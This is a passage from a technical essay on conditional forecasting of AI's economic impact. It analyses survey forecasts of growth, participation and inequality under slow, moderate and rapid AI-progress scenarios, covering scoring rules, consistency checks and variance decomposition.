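Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too heavily on the past data, which the survey displayed prominently. If so, this anchoring would make their forecasts for the different worlds more alike than their beliefs. Suppose every answer is halfway between a respondent's true belief and the recent growth rate of 2.4%. Economists who answer 2.0% for the slow world and 3.3% for the rapid one would then actually expect 1.6% and 4.2%, and the gap between their true expectations would be twice the reported one.

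Past growth is good evidence about the slow world, which resembles the past. It is weaker evidence about the rapid world, because no past economy had AI that could outperform people at most tasks. Still, electricity and computers were also unprecedented, and neither made the US economy grow by 15% a year.

The written reasons give only mixed support for anchoring. Superforecasters were the only group whose most common reason for their growth forecasts was the historical trend, but they forecast faster growth in the rapid world than economists did. LEAP's similar forecasts don't rule out anchoring, since its panellists may have seen the same data.

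### Quantities that lose their meaning

A measure that is useful today, such as the share of working hours in which people use AI, can become misleading in an extreme world. Suppose a firm's staff work 100 hours and use AI in 60 of them. If AI then takes over 50 of those 60 hours completely, the staff work 50 hours and use AI in 10 of them. The share falls from 60% to 20% even though AI is doing far more of the work. The superforecasters' low forecast of 33% for 2050 could therefore mean that they expect firms to adopt AI slowly, or that they expect AI to do many jobs without human help.

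GDP has a similar problem. If people stop paying lawyers to write their wills and use a chatbot they already subscribe to, they get the same service, but the lawyers' fees disappear from GDP. Korinek and colleagues note that the value of AI people use at home lies largely outside GDP. A few respondents to the economists' survey also doubted that private wealth would mean the same thing in 2050. If the government owned the leading AI companies and paid everyone an income from them, the richest tenth's share of private wealth would matter much less.

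Organisers can reduce this problem by asking about several quantities, including physical ones such as electricity use. A kilowatt-hour is the same amount of energy in any world, although electricity use is only loosely related to how well people live. The median economist expects AI to use 7.4% of US electricity by 2030 in the rapid world and 2.3% in the slow one.

### A rapid world that is too mild

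Some people in the AI industry expect more progress by 2030 than the rapid scenario describes, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios may not capture these views. Such futures still belong to the rapid world, so the forecast within that world should account for them.

A median is a poor way to account for the chance that AI goes far beyond the rapid scenario. Suppose that, within the rapid world, a forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI will stay close to the scenario and growth will be 3%, and a 20% chance that AI will go far beyond it and growth will be 15%. The median is 3%, which does not reflect the second possibility, as in Murray's example, but the 90th percentile is 15%. The median economist's 90th percentile of 5.5% for 2030 suggests that most economists did not have such a future in mind, or thought it very unlikely. Adding a fourth world, in which AI goes far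 beyond the rapid scenario, would have made them consider it explicitly.

### Dates that do not match

The panel will judge AI as it is at the end of 2030, but the growth forecasts cover 2025 to 2029 and the participation forecasts are for the beginning of 2030. The economic outcomes labelled "2030" therefore come almost a year before the AI capabilities that are supposed to explain them. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, it will more than triple between the beginning and end of 2030.

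This makes the growth forecasts for the rapid world harder to interpret. An average of 3.3% could mean steady growth throughout the five years, or growth of 2.4% for four years and about 7% in 2029. Even if growth reached 15% in 2029, as in Murray's fast world, the five-year average would be just under 5%, which is below the median economist's 90th percentile. And if the decisive advances in AI came during 2030, the average would not include their effects.

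The mismatch cannot explain all of the economists' caution. By 2045, firms in the rapid world would have had about fifteen years to adopt the AI of 2030, yet the median economist still expects growth of only 3.5% over the following five years. For the near term, it would be better to ask about growth in 2031 alone, because that year comes after the AI of 2030 and a five-year average can hide a sudden acceleration.

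### Assuming a test result instead of a world

METR's pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute in August 2025 conditioned forecasts on particular test results instead of whole scenarios. The 8 experts and 10 superforecasters first estimated the chance that AI progress would at least triple in speed before 2029. They then estimated it again, assuming that by 2027 AI had matched or beaten top human researchers in various tests of AI research.

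The pilot measured progress by "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in methods. If developers use twice as much computing power and find methods that need only half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. Progress would count as three times as fast if effective compute grew by as large a factor in any two-year period as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

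Without any assumption, the median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. When they assumed that AI outperformed human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects, the figures were 20.5% and 18%, so the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5. METR concludes that seeing whether AI can do such projects would resolve most of the disagreement about acceleration.

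The superforecasters apparently doubted AI would get that far by 2027. A forecaster who gives acceleration an 18% chance if AI succeeds, and an 8% chance overall, can give AI's success at most a 44% chance, because 44% of 18% is about 8%. The experts' answers hardly changed, so they either expected AI to succeed anyway or thought its success would make little difference.

Another condition was a high score on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people about a day. Neither group thought this would be very informative, since many participants already expected AI to reach such a score by 2027. A condition has to be uncertain to be useful, because learning that an expected result has happened can't raise a forecast much. Someone who was 90% sure of the result and gave acceleration an 8% chance could raise that chance to at most 8.9%.

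The participants also forecast four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, while the experts' was above 18%. Both groups gave higher probabilities when they assumed progress had become three or ten times as fast, but the gap remained. The two groups had nearly agreed on how likely acceleration was if AI could do month-long projects, but they disagreed about what acceleration would do to the world.

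If the condition is a test result, researchers can settle it by running the test and publishing the score, without a vote on whether progress in robotics matters more than progress in writing novels. A test result also doesn't combine several kinds of progress, so it shows more precisely which belief divides two groups.

However, when a condition is narrow, forecasters have to imagine the rest of the world for themselves. Most experts in the pilot took a threefold acceleration to mean that artificial general intelligence had arrived, while the superforecasters were divided on this. Some of their disagreement about disasters and energy may therefore have come from assuming different kinds of AI. The results are also fragile. With eight experts, the median is the average of the fourth and fifth highest answers, and on several questions the participants' estimates differed by factors of a hundred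 or more.

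## Combining, checking and scoring the two levels

A world forecast and a set of object forecasts together imply an unconditional forecast. By the law of total probability, we find the overall chance of an event by multiplying its chance in each world by the probability of that world and adding the results. The same rule works for means. Karger and colleagues also asked for the unconditional forecast directly, so we can compare the two. With the economists' average probabilities and their median forecasts of growth up to 2030, the calculation is:

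0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 = 2.47

The economists' stated unconditional forecast was 2.5%, which is almost the same. The table repeats the calculation for other groups and for 2050.

| | Implied growth, 2030 | Stated growth, 2030 | Implied growth, 2050 | Stated growth, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| AI experts | 2.8% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.6% | 2.5% | 2.6% | 2.5% |

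The AI experts' answers for 2050 are 0.7 percentage points apart. The experts may have neglected the faster worlds when they wrote their unconditional forecasts, but a gap like this can also appear when every forecaster is consistent.

One reason is that the calculation uses group figures. Suppose one forecaster gives the rapid world a 50% chance and expects 9% growth there, while another gives it 10% and expects 3%. Both expect 2% growth otherwise. Their unconditional means are 5.5% and 2.1%, which average 3.8%. But if we first average their probabilities (30%) and their forecasts for the rapid world (6%), and then calculate the unconditional mean, we get 3.2%.

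This probably isn't what happened with the AI experts, because those who thought rapid progress was more likely expected about as much growth from it as the others did. A more likely reason is that the survey collected medians, and the law of total probability does not hold for medians.

### How far a median can stray

Suppose a forecaster gives the rapid world a 40% chance. They expect labour force participation to be around 40% in that world (standard deviation 2 points) and around 60% in the others (standard deviation 1 point). The weighted average of the two medians is 52%, but the median of the mixture is 59%. If the probability of the rapid world rises to 60%, the weighted average falls to 48%, while the median of the mixture falls to 42%. A forecaster who reports 59% in the first case and 42% in the second is therefore consistent, even though these answers differ from the weighted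 averages by seven and six points.

The median of a mixture can't be lower than the lowest median among the worlds or higher than the highest. In the example, participation has a 50% chance of being below 40% in the rapid world and almost no chance in the others, so the overall chance must be less than half and the overall median can't be below 40%.

### The survey's checks

Karger and colleagues checked every respondent's median forecasts and flagged an answer if:

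- the unconditional forecast was far from the weighted average of the forecasts for the three worlds;
- the unconditional forecast was outside the range of those three forecasts;
- the forecasts did not move in one direction from slow to moderate to rapid progress;
- the respondent expected AI progress to have the opposite effect from the one that more than 85% of participants expected;
- the effect of AI progress changed direction between 2030 and 2050;
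- a forecast was implausible, such as growth below −2% or above 30%;
- unemployment and the shares of workers in three broad sectors added up to more than 100%.

The paper defines "far from the weighted average" as a gap of more than five times the unconditional forecast. Someone who forecast 2.5% growth would have passed unless their other answers implied growth above 15% or below −10%. Nobody who forecast 60% participation could have failed, because the implied figure would have to exceed 360%. "Five times" may be a misprint for 5%. With a 5% threshold, someone who forecast 2.5% growth would pass only if their other answers implied growth between about 2.4% and 2.6%, and the check would flag many people whose medians differed from their means for good reasons.

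The researchers emailed the experts and superforecasters whose answers they had flagged, explained the problem and invited them to revise their answers. They told respondents to keep any answer that reflected their real beliefs, and offered an extra $50 to those who spent a long time on the review. They did not contact members of the public.

After the revisions, the researchers excluded an answer only if the unconditional forecast was still outside the range of the forecasts for the three worlds. For growth up to 2030, this left 66 of the 69 economists, 47 of the 52 AI experts, 35 of the 38 superforecasters and 295 of the 401 members of the public. The public lost a larger share partly because its members had no chance to revise their answers.

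The revisions and exclusions together lowered the economists' median growth forecast for the rapid world from 3.5% to 3.3%, and the AI experts' from 4.0% to 3.7%. These changes are small, but some of the flags could have pressured people with unusual views. A respondent who thought rapid progress would cause unrest and reduce growth was consistent, but received an email because most others disagreed. Sending emails only about contradictions and likely typing errors would have been safer.

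### Working out a forecast that nobody gave

The survey did not ask for ranges under slow or moderate progress, so Karger and colleagues treated the two as a single world and derived the range that would make the other answers consistent.

They first fitted a distribution to each respondent's percentiles, using a bell curve for growth. We can follow the steps by treating the economists' median answers as those of one person who gives the rapid world a 14% chance. This person's mean for the combined slow and moderate world is (2.5 − 0.14 × 3.3) / 0.86, or 2.37%.

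For the spread, we can apply the law of total probability to the mean of growth squared, which equals the variance (the square of the standard deviation) plus the square of the mean. The calculation has three steps:

1. The unconditional forecast has 10th and 90th percentiles of 1.0% and 4.0%, so its standard deviation is about 1.17 and its mean square is 1.17² + 2.5² = 7.62.
2. The percentiles for the rapid world are 1.2% and 5.5%, so its standard deviation is about 1.68 and its mean square is 1.68² + 3.3² = 13.71.
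3. The mean square for the combined world is therefore (7.62 − 0.14 × 13.71) / 0.86 = 6.63. Subtracting 2.37² leaves a variance of about 1.0.

Suppose another person gives the same forecast for the rapid world but thinks that world has a 40% chance, and gives an unconditional range of only 1.5% to 3.5%. The same steps produce a variance of about −1.6. A variance can't be negative because it is an average of squared distances, so no distribution for the combined world would make this person's answers consistent.

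This person gives the rapid world a 40% chance, and their forecast for that world implies a 45% chance of growth above 3.5%. The overall chance of growth above 3.5% must then be at least 18%, which contradicts the 10% implied by their unconditional forecast.

Karger and colleagues dropped answers with a negative variance from their analysis of disagreement. The table shows the shares they dropped, and its last row covers growth, participation, household income, unemployment and wealth inequality at both dates.

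| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | General public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth, 2030 | 7.0% | 22.2% | 17.4% | 37.9% |
| GDP growth, 2050 | 15.6% | 12.5% | 8.7% | 40.5% |
| Participation, 2030 | 10.3% | 17.6% | 14.3% | 27.1% |
| Participation, 2050 | 8.1% | 24.2% | 4.8% | 41.8% |
| Range over all questions | 5.7–15.6% | 9.7–30.0% | 0–17.4% | 22.1–41.8% |

These figures come from a table in the paper's appendix. The main text gives a different range for economists, 11% to 21%, without explanation. The table is probably more reliable because it has a separate figure for every question.

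The researchers note that a negative variance can come from their choice of distribution as well as from a respondent's mistake. The distribution is most likely to be at fault for people who expect the two-peaked future that Murray describes. Suppose a forecaster sees an 8% chance of growth around 15% and otherwise expects around 2%, with the same spreads as in Murray's example. The correct unconditional percentiles are 0.8%, 2.1% and 4.0%, because the fast world is too unlikely to affect even the 90th percentile much. A bell curve fitted to these numbers leaves out the fast world almost entirely, so the calculation produces a negative variance. The researchers would have dropped this forecaster as inconsistent, although the answers were exactly right. This probably had little effect on the economists' results, because few of them expected growth near 15%, but it may have mattered more for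 the AI experts.

Consistency may also be a sign of accuracy. FutureSearch, a company that develops AI forecasting systems, found that it could predict an AI agent's accuracy before any of the questions had an answer, by measuring how far the agent's forecasts had to move to become consistent. A forecaster can still be perfectly consistent and wrong, and it is unknown whether the finding also applies to economists.

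### Combining many people's forecasts

Once each person's answers are consistent, organisers have to combine them. For their main results, Karger and colleagues took the median of each percentile separately. This gives an 80% range of 1.2% to 5.5%, from the 10th percentile to the 90th, for the economists' forecasts of growth in the rapid world up to 2030.

They also made a mixture of everyone's distributions, which gives a wider range of 1.2% to 6.4% because it includes disagreement between forecasters. Each forecaster's weight for a world is proportional to the probability they gave it. Someone who gave the rapid world a 40% chance counts four times as much in the forecast for that world as someone who gave it 10%. Without these weights, combining the forecasts for each world would not give the average of the individual mixtures.

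The wider range is better for studying disagreement, but the researchers warn that it may not be the best prediction. Forecasters are well calibrated if, for example, outcomes fall within their 80% ranges 80% of the time. Averaging the distributions of well-calibrated forecasters produces a forecast that is not well calibrated.

Central banks have a similar problem combining scenarios with probabilities. Adrian, Giannone and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Uncertainty in Monetary Policy*, describe separate traditions of using narrative scenarios without probabilities and probability distributions with little economic explanation. They treat both the banks' main forecasts and their scenarios as conditional predictions, much as two-level forecasters do.

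### Scoring each level

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. One proper rule is the logarithmic score, which *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (2011) traces to a proposal by I. J. Good in 1952. In its simplest form, it is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. A forecaster who was certain and right scores 0, and lower probabilities give more negative scores.

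This score suits two-level forecasting because it splits into a part for the world and a part for the object. Suppose a forecaster gives the rapid world a 20% chance and, within it, gives growth above 4% a 50% chance. The probability of both is 10%. If both happen, the score is:

ln 0.1 = ln 0.2 + ln 0.5

The score of −2.30 is the sum of −1.61 for the world and −0.69 for growth, so the forecaster lost more points on the world. *Calibration Scoring Rules for Practical Prediction Training* (2018) points out that scores add in this way for independent events. They also add here, even though growth depends on the world, because the 50% assumes that the rapid world has arrived. *Minimum scoring rule inference* (2014) shows more generally how to build a proper score by adding proper scores for separate parts of a forecast, including conditional ones.

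Scoring the two levels separately shows what each forecaster got right. Suppose an engineer gives the rapid world a 60% chance, and growth above 5% a 10% chance if that world arrives. An economist puts the same chances at 10% and 60%. If the rapid world arrives and growth exceeds 5%, the engineer scores better on which world arrived and the economist scores better on growth within it.

| | World score | Object score | Total |
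|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | −0.51 | −2.30 | −2.81 |
| Economist | −2.30 | −0.51 | −2.81 |
| Engineer's world forecast with economist's object forecast | −0.51 | −0.51 | −1.02 |

The engineer and the economist each gave the full outcome a 6% chance, so scoring only that forecast would make them look equally poor, even though each knew something the other didn't. Combining the engineer's view of AI with the economist's view of growth would have given the outcome a 36% chance.

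The squared-error score is also proper, and organisers can use it for each level separately, but the two scores don't add up to the score for the combined forecast. In the earlier example, the penalties are 0.64 for the world and 0.25 for growth, a total of 0.89, while the penalty for the combined forecast of 10% is 0.81.

Even with a good scoring rule, we can't learn much about a forecaster's judgement from one event. If we turn out to be in the rapid world, a forecaster who gave it 40% will have done better than one who gave it 14%, but only by a factor of about three. That is some evidence of better judgement, but far from proof. Adding more questions about the same world doesn't help, because only one scenario in the economists' survey can turn out to be right in 2030.

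Scoring the survey's object forecasts will also be difficult. The institute expects to learn over time whose predictions were most accurate, but the researchers collected only medians for the slow and moderate worlds, to which the economists gave an 86% chance. With only a median, they can measure how far a forecast was from the actual figure but can't tell directly whether the forecaster was overconfident. The derived range for slow and moderate progress can be used to check this only for people whose answers were consistent.

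### Forecasts for worlds that never arrive

If moderate progress wins the vote in 2030, nobody will be able to score the forecasts for the slow and rapid worlds, because we won't know how much the economy would have grown in either. The survey's most striking results concern the rapid world, and by the economists' own estimate, there is an 86% chance that nobody will be able to score them.

Forecasters may still have a reason to be honest. Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, explains that a proper score remains proper even if the organisers are unlikely to use it. For example, researchers could ask people which of ten studies would replicate, then repeat only one of them. Forecasters gain nothing by giving a false answer about a study, because it would worsen their expected score if that study were chosen.

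Forecasters have less incentive to work hard on a forecast that will be scored only if a particular world occurs. If that world has a 14% chance, a $100 prize for accuracy is worth about $14 on average, which will not pay for much research. The economists' survey lacked even this incentive because its prizes were for written reasoning.

Some worlds would also make the prize worthless. Lehmann gives the example of an employee who must estimate the chance that their firm will go bankrupt, but will be paid only if it survives. The employee's best answer is zero, whatever the real risk. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress*, Sempere applies the same reasoning to extreme wealth, because a prize matters less to someone who has become unimaginably rich. He also points out that a forecast of disaster may lead people to prevent it. Organisers could ask for the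 risk assuming nobody takes precautions, but they could not score the answer if somebody did.

### Conditional markets

Prediction markets cancel conditional bets when the condition is not met. In a market on growth in the rapid world, traders would buy and sell contracts whose value depended on growth, and everyone would get their money back if the rapid world did not arrive.

This is fair, but it gives traders little reason to correct a wrong price. Suppose a trader puts up $100 for four years and loses about $17 in interest that a bank would have paid at 4% a year. If the rapid world has a 14% chance, the trader needs an expected profit of about $121 in that world to break even. A badly wrong price could therefore go uncorrected unless the market paid interest on traders' deposits.

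Traders also consider what a condition reveals about facts they can't observe. Suppose there is a 30% chance that large firms are secretly planning layoffs, which would raise unemployment from 5% to 8%. The government can see the plans. It will start a retraining programme with 90% probability if the layoffs are coming and 10% if they aren't, and the programme will lower unemployment by half a percentage point.

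Traders know that the retraining programme would be a sign of layoffs. If the government starts it, the chance of layoffs is about 79%, so the market forecasts unemployment of 6.9%. Without the programme, the chance of layoffs is about 5% and the forecast is 5.1%. A minister who compared the two forecasts would conclude that the programme raises unemployment by 1.8 percentage points, when in fact the programme lowers it.

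Like the survey's forecasts for the rapid world, these prices are correct as conditional forecasts and misleading only as estimates of cause and effect.

### Partial remedies

Organisers can get scores without waiting for the 2030 verdict by using conditions with early dates. For example, they could ask what share of firms will use AI agents at the end of 2027 if METR reports a task length of at least 200 hours by the middle of that year. Forecasters would learn within a year or so whether they understood the connection between capability and adoption.

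Skill at short forecasts may not carry over to long ones. Sempere suggests that short-term forecasters learn to expect little change, which could make their forecasts over decades worse. He imagines a catastrophe with a 2% chance each year, which would take 50 years to occur on average. Until it happens, people who predict almost no risk will have a better record than those who correctly say 2%.

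Organisers can also ask many small conditional questions. If 20 independent conditions each have a 14% chance of being met, there is a 95% chance that at least one will be, and on average almost three will be. But many of the conditions would depend on the same AI progress, so they would tend to succeed or fail together. Choosing conditions from different areas, such as robotics, chip supply and regulation, would help. Sempere also recommends asking several overlapping questions about a vague concept, though he notes that this costs more and can bore the forecasters.

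Organisers could also score forecasters against one another. In reciprocal scoring, which Ezra Karger and other researchers proposed in 2021, they divide forecasters randomly into groups and reward each group for giving a median forecast close to another group's. Organisers don't need to know what happened, so they could score forecasts for all three worlds immediately.

Lehmann describes a randomised trial of the idea with 1,284 people and ten forecasting tasks. Some participants had no incentive to be accurate, some earned rewards based on real outcomes, and some earned rewards for predicting the answers of a team of superforecasters. Those who tried to match the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. But the trial did not test the method in its proposed form, in which groups of similar people predict one another, and participants may have treated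 the superforecasters' answers as almost the same as the truth.

Lehmann reviews more than 25 methods for scoring people without knowing the truth and concludes that the evidence is still too weak to recommend them. Many are so complicated that participants can't see how their answers affect their rewards. Simpler methods can discourage people from using what only they know. For example, if two people earn a reward for giving a picture the same label, someone who recognises an Iberian lynx has an incentive to write just "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species.

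The same problem could be serious in AI forecasting. About 23% of the economists forecast growth of at least 5% in the rapid world up to 2030, above the median of 3.3%. If their reward depended on matching other economists, they would do better to answer 3.3%, and the organisers would lose the forecasts that differed most from the consensus. Reciprocal scoring would therefore work best as a small bonus for careful work, with larger rewards for forecasts that can be checked against what happens.

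## Testing whether the worlds really differ

Forecasting each world separately takes extra work, which is worthwhile only if the answer depends on the world. We can check this by asking how much of the uncertainty would disappear if we knew which world was coming. If knowing this would leave growth almost as hard to predict, the split adds little to the growth forecast.

The law of total variance turns this into a calculation. Let Y be economic growth and W the world. Then:

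Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | W)] + Var(E[Y | W])

The bar means "given", and E is an average weighted by probability. The total variance of growth is the average variance inside the worlds (the within-world variance) plus the variance of the worlds' mean growth rates (the between-world variance). The between-world share of the total is the fraction of the variance that knowing the world would remove, on average.

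With two worlds, the between-world variance is p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of one world and d is the gap between the mean growth rates. In Murray's example, p is 6/13 and d is 13 points, so the between-world variance is 42. The standard deviations within the worlds are 1 and 2 points, which give an average within-world variance of 2.4. Uncertainty about which world we are in therefore accounts for about 95% of the total variance.

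### An example with two forecasters

Karger and colleagues illustrate the calculation with two invented forecasters, treating slow and moderate progress as a single world, as they do for the real answers.

| | Chance of rapid world | Growth in rapid world | Growth otherwise | Overall mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster A | 40% | 8% | 2% | 4.4% |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 6% | 2.4% | 2.8% |

Both forecasters have a standard deviation of 0.9 points in the rapid world and 0.6 points otherwise. Giving them equal weight, the chance of the rapid world is 25%. A gave that world four times the probability that B did, so A's forecast counts four times as much there, and mean growth is 0.8 × 8 + 0.2 × 6 = 7.6%. In the other world, A has 40% of the weight and B has 60%, so the mean is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 2.4 = 2.24%. The gap is 5.36 points, and the between-world variance is:

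0.25 × 0.75 × 5.36² = 5.39

Some of the within-world variance is each forecaster's own uncertainty, which comes to 0.25 × 0.9² + 0.75 × 0.6² = 0.47. The rest is disagreement between A and B, who expect different growth in the same world. The variance of their two means is 0.64 in the rapid world and 0.04 in the other, for a weighted average of 0.19. The total variance is 5.39 + 0.47 + 0.19 = 6.05, and 89% of it is between worlds.

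We can divide the between-world variance in the same way. Most of it comes from each forecaster's uncertainty about which world is coming. With a gap of 5.36 points, this uncertainty contributes 0.4 × 0.6 × 5.36² = 6.90 for A and 0.1 × 0.9 × 5.36² = 2.59 for B, an average of 4.74. The remaining 0.65 comes from A and B's disagreement about how likely the rapid world is.

The table compares the example with the economists' real forecasts of growth up to 2030.

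| Source of variance | Invented example | Economists |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about which world is coming | 78% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about how likely each world is | 11% | 0.3% |
| Uncertainty about growth within a world | 7.8% | 78.7% |
| Disagreement about growth within a world | 3.1% | 16.1% |

### What the real forecasts show

Only 5.1% of the variance in the economists' combined growth forecast is between worlds. The forecast's standard deviation is 1.49 points, and learning which world was coming would reduce it to about 1.46 on average. Learning that progress would be rapid would raise it to 1.98 points, because the economists are less sure what would happen in that world.

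The result is similar for the other groups and quantities. Karger and colleagues repeated the calculation for growth, participation, household income, unemployment and wealth inequality at both dates. The largest between-world share is 7.0%, for the general public's forecasts of growth up to 2030. The share for the economists' forecasts of household income in 2050 rounds to zero.

Combining the slow and moderate worlds makes these shares somewhat too small, since any difference between the two counts as variance within a world. Using the economists' average probabilities and their median growth forecasts for all three worlds raises the between-world share of the total variance from 5.1% to only about 8.5%.

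### The dispute with Cunningham

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters disagree mainly about how fast AI capabilities will improve, and much less about how quickly firms will adopt AI or how easily it can replace human services. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion. Among the economists in their study, disagreement about growth within a given world accounts for 16.1% of the variance, while disagreement about how likely each world is accounts for 0.3%.

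The contrast is even greater for labour force participation in 2050. Disagreement within worlds makes up 39.7% of the variance for economists and 61.7% for AI experts, while disagreement about the probabilities accounts for less than 1% in both groups. The AI experts' disagreement about how AI would affect participation is larger than their own uncertainty about it.

The 0.3% is small because economists expect similar growth in either world, even though they disagree considerably about how likely the rapid world is. The published variances imply that their probabilities for the rapid world typically differ from the average by about 8 percentage points, and that mean growth is only about 1 point higher in that world. Multiplying the two gives a difference of 0.08 points in expected growth. If economists expected growth to differ by 13 points between the worlds, as in Murray's example, the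 same disagreement about AI would change their growth forecasts by about 1 point.

Cunningham also compared different forecasts from those that Karger and colleagues collected. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham 2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to annual growth, from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. Many of these estimates are based on very different assumptions about AI. Acemoglu, whose estimate is the lowest, assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. Korinek and his coauthor Donghyun Suh assume that AI can do every task within 20 years. Karger and colleagues told all their respondents to assume the same scenarios. Cunningham could therefore be right about the published estimates even if Karger and colleagues are right about the economists they surveyed.

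Published estimates of AI's economic effects differ over more than capabilities. In GATE, a model by the research group Epoch AI, growth can exceed 20% a year when AI has automated 30% of tasks. Acemoglu estimates that automating 4.6% of tasks would raise productivity by 0.71% over ten years. Scaling this up to 30% of tasks gives 4.6% over ten years, or less than half a percentage point a year. The comparison is rough because Acemoglu's method is meant for small changes, but that alone can't explain such a large difference.

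Part of the difference is that GATE assumes a vast supply of AI labour, while Acemoglu assumes firms save an average of 27% of labour costs on each automated task. This could count as a disagreement about AI or about economics, depending on where we draw the line between them. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) traces a similar range of forecasts to three assumptions and argues that each leads to predictions we can already test.

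The survey calculation combines slow and moderate progress into one world. It therefore counts economists' disagreement about which of the two will happen as disagreement within that world, although it is disagreement about AI. The effect is probably small. If the share of the combined world's probability that economists assign to slow progress has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, and growth is 0.6 percentage points lower under slow progress than under moderate progress, this disagreement accounts for a little over 1% of the total variance. Even if it were counted as disagreement about AI, disagreement about economic effects would still account for much more of the variance.

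### One economy or two

The survey gives little support to the assumption behind Murray's argument for two-level forecasting, that AI will either transform the economy or leave it much as it was. The median forecasts of annual growth in the rapid world are between 3% and just over 5%, depending on the group and date, and the economists' forecasts for the different worlds overlap heavily. When Karger and colleagues combine the economists' distributions for growth up to 2030, the median in the rapid world is 3.4%, which is at the upper end of the middle half of the unconditional distribution (1.6% to 3.4%).

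If growth in each world follows a bell curve, the mixture can have two peaks only if the means differ by more than twice the smaller standard deviation. For the economists, the means would have to differ by more than 2.7 points, but they differ by about 1 point.

One is that the rapid world has a low probability, which reduces its share of the variance whatever happens there: p(1 − p) is 0.25 when two worlds are equally likely but only 0.12 when one has a 14% chance. However, the small gap in growth between the economists' two worlds matters much more. Making those worlds equally likely would raise the between-world share only to 8%. A forecaster who gives the rapid world a 14% chance, but expects 15% growth there and 2.4% otherwise, would have a between-world share of 93% with the spreads from Murray's example.

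Respondents may also have stayed too close to past growth rates. If this anchoring halved the gap between the worlds, the true gap is 2 points and the between-world variance is four times as large. That would raise its share of the total variance to about 18%, assuming the spreads within each world are correct.

| | Chance of rapid world | Gap in mean growth | Between-world share | Fall in standard deviation if we knew the world |
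|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth up to 2030 | 13% | 1.0 points | 5% | 3% |
| With equally likely worlds | 50% | 1.0 points | 8% | 4% |
| With anchoring removed | 13% | 2.0 points | 18% | 9% |
| With both changes | 50% | 2.0 points | 26% | 14% |
| Two invented forecasters | 25% | 5.4 points | 89% | 67% |
| Murray's example | 46% | 13 points | 95% | 77% |

The economists' 13% in the table is slightly below their average of 14.0% because it leaves out those whose answers were inconsistent.

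A more technical objection is that Karger and colleagues capped extreme outcomes to stop a few forecasts from dominating the variance. They counted growth above 10% as 10%, which would include Murray's 15%. For someone who expects 2.4% growth otherwise, the cap reduces the gap from 12.6 to 7.6 percentage points and the between-world variance by almost two-thirds. The cap matters most for the AI experts, some of whom forecast growth well above 10%. The researchers also counted participation below 45% in 2050 as 45%. Economists gave such outcomes roughly a one-in-seven chance in the rapid world, so this limit matters too.

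Each scenario bundles several kinds of progress, which could also make some disagreements about AI look like disagreements about economics. Karger and colleagues accept that this would weaken their case against Cunningham. But disagreement about growth in the rapid world makes up only 5.6% of the total variance, so confusion about that world cannot explain much of the result. Most of the disagreement within worlds is about the combined slow and moderate world, where the scenarios are closer to present-day AI.

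The survey may also have included too few people who expect explosive growth. Fortune (2026) reports that "We Must Act Now", a statement released in July 2026, warned that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. Its backers include the chief economists of OpenAI and Anthropic. Some economists therefore take the possibility seriously, but the statement gives no probabilities, and someone who saw a 5% chance of such a transformation could reasonably sign it.

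Someone can build a model that produces explosive growth without forecasting it. Cunningham quotes Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, as saying he does not expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years, although the model can produce that figure with reasonable assumptions. Epoch AI argues against high confidence that explosive growth is impossible or that it is certain.

Adding a few believers to the survey would mainly increase disagreement within the rapid world, because most respondents would still expect moderate growth there. But each believer would expect the two worlds to be very different. A test on the combined forecasts can therefore reject the split even when it would be useful to some respondents.

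### Evidence on sudden thresholds

The economists may be wrong, so it is worth checking whether AI's capabilities and adoption have moved in jumps. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) asked experienced workers to judge AI responses to more than 6,000 kinds of text-based work, collecting over 60,000 ratings of 41 models. A response counted as a success if a manager would accept it without edits.

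Mertens and colleagues found that AI progress has been a "rising tide", with steady improvement across short and long tasks alike. If it came in "crashing waves" instead, models would go from nearly always failing at a type of task to nearly always succeeding within a short time. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the success rate of the best models rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to 70% in the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, the rate for most tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030.

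The length of a task also mattered less than in METR's software tests. From a starting success rate of 60%, making a task ten times as long reduced success by about 7 percentage points. Mertens and colleagues estimate from METR's data that the same change would reduce success on METR's tasks by about 26 points. They think this is most likely because METR's tasks are more like puzzles with a single right answer, while most office work can be done acceptably in many ways.

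We can use these slopes to estimate how long AI would take to go from succeeding at 20% of a type of task to 80%. For the office tasks, it would take almost eight years at the measured pace. For METR's tasks, it would take about five years if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months, but less than two if it doubles every two and a half months, the more recent pace. In the earlier toy model, where the change could begin at any time in the twenty years before the forecast date, these durations imply chances of 38%, 25% and 9% that the date falls during the change. Only the fastest case leaves little chance of this, and adoption would take additional time.

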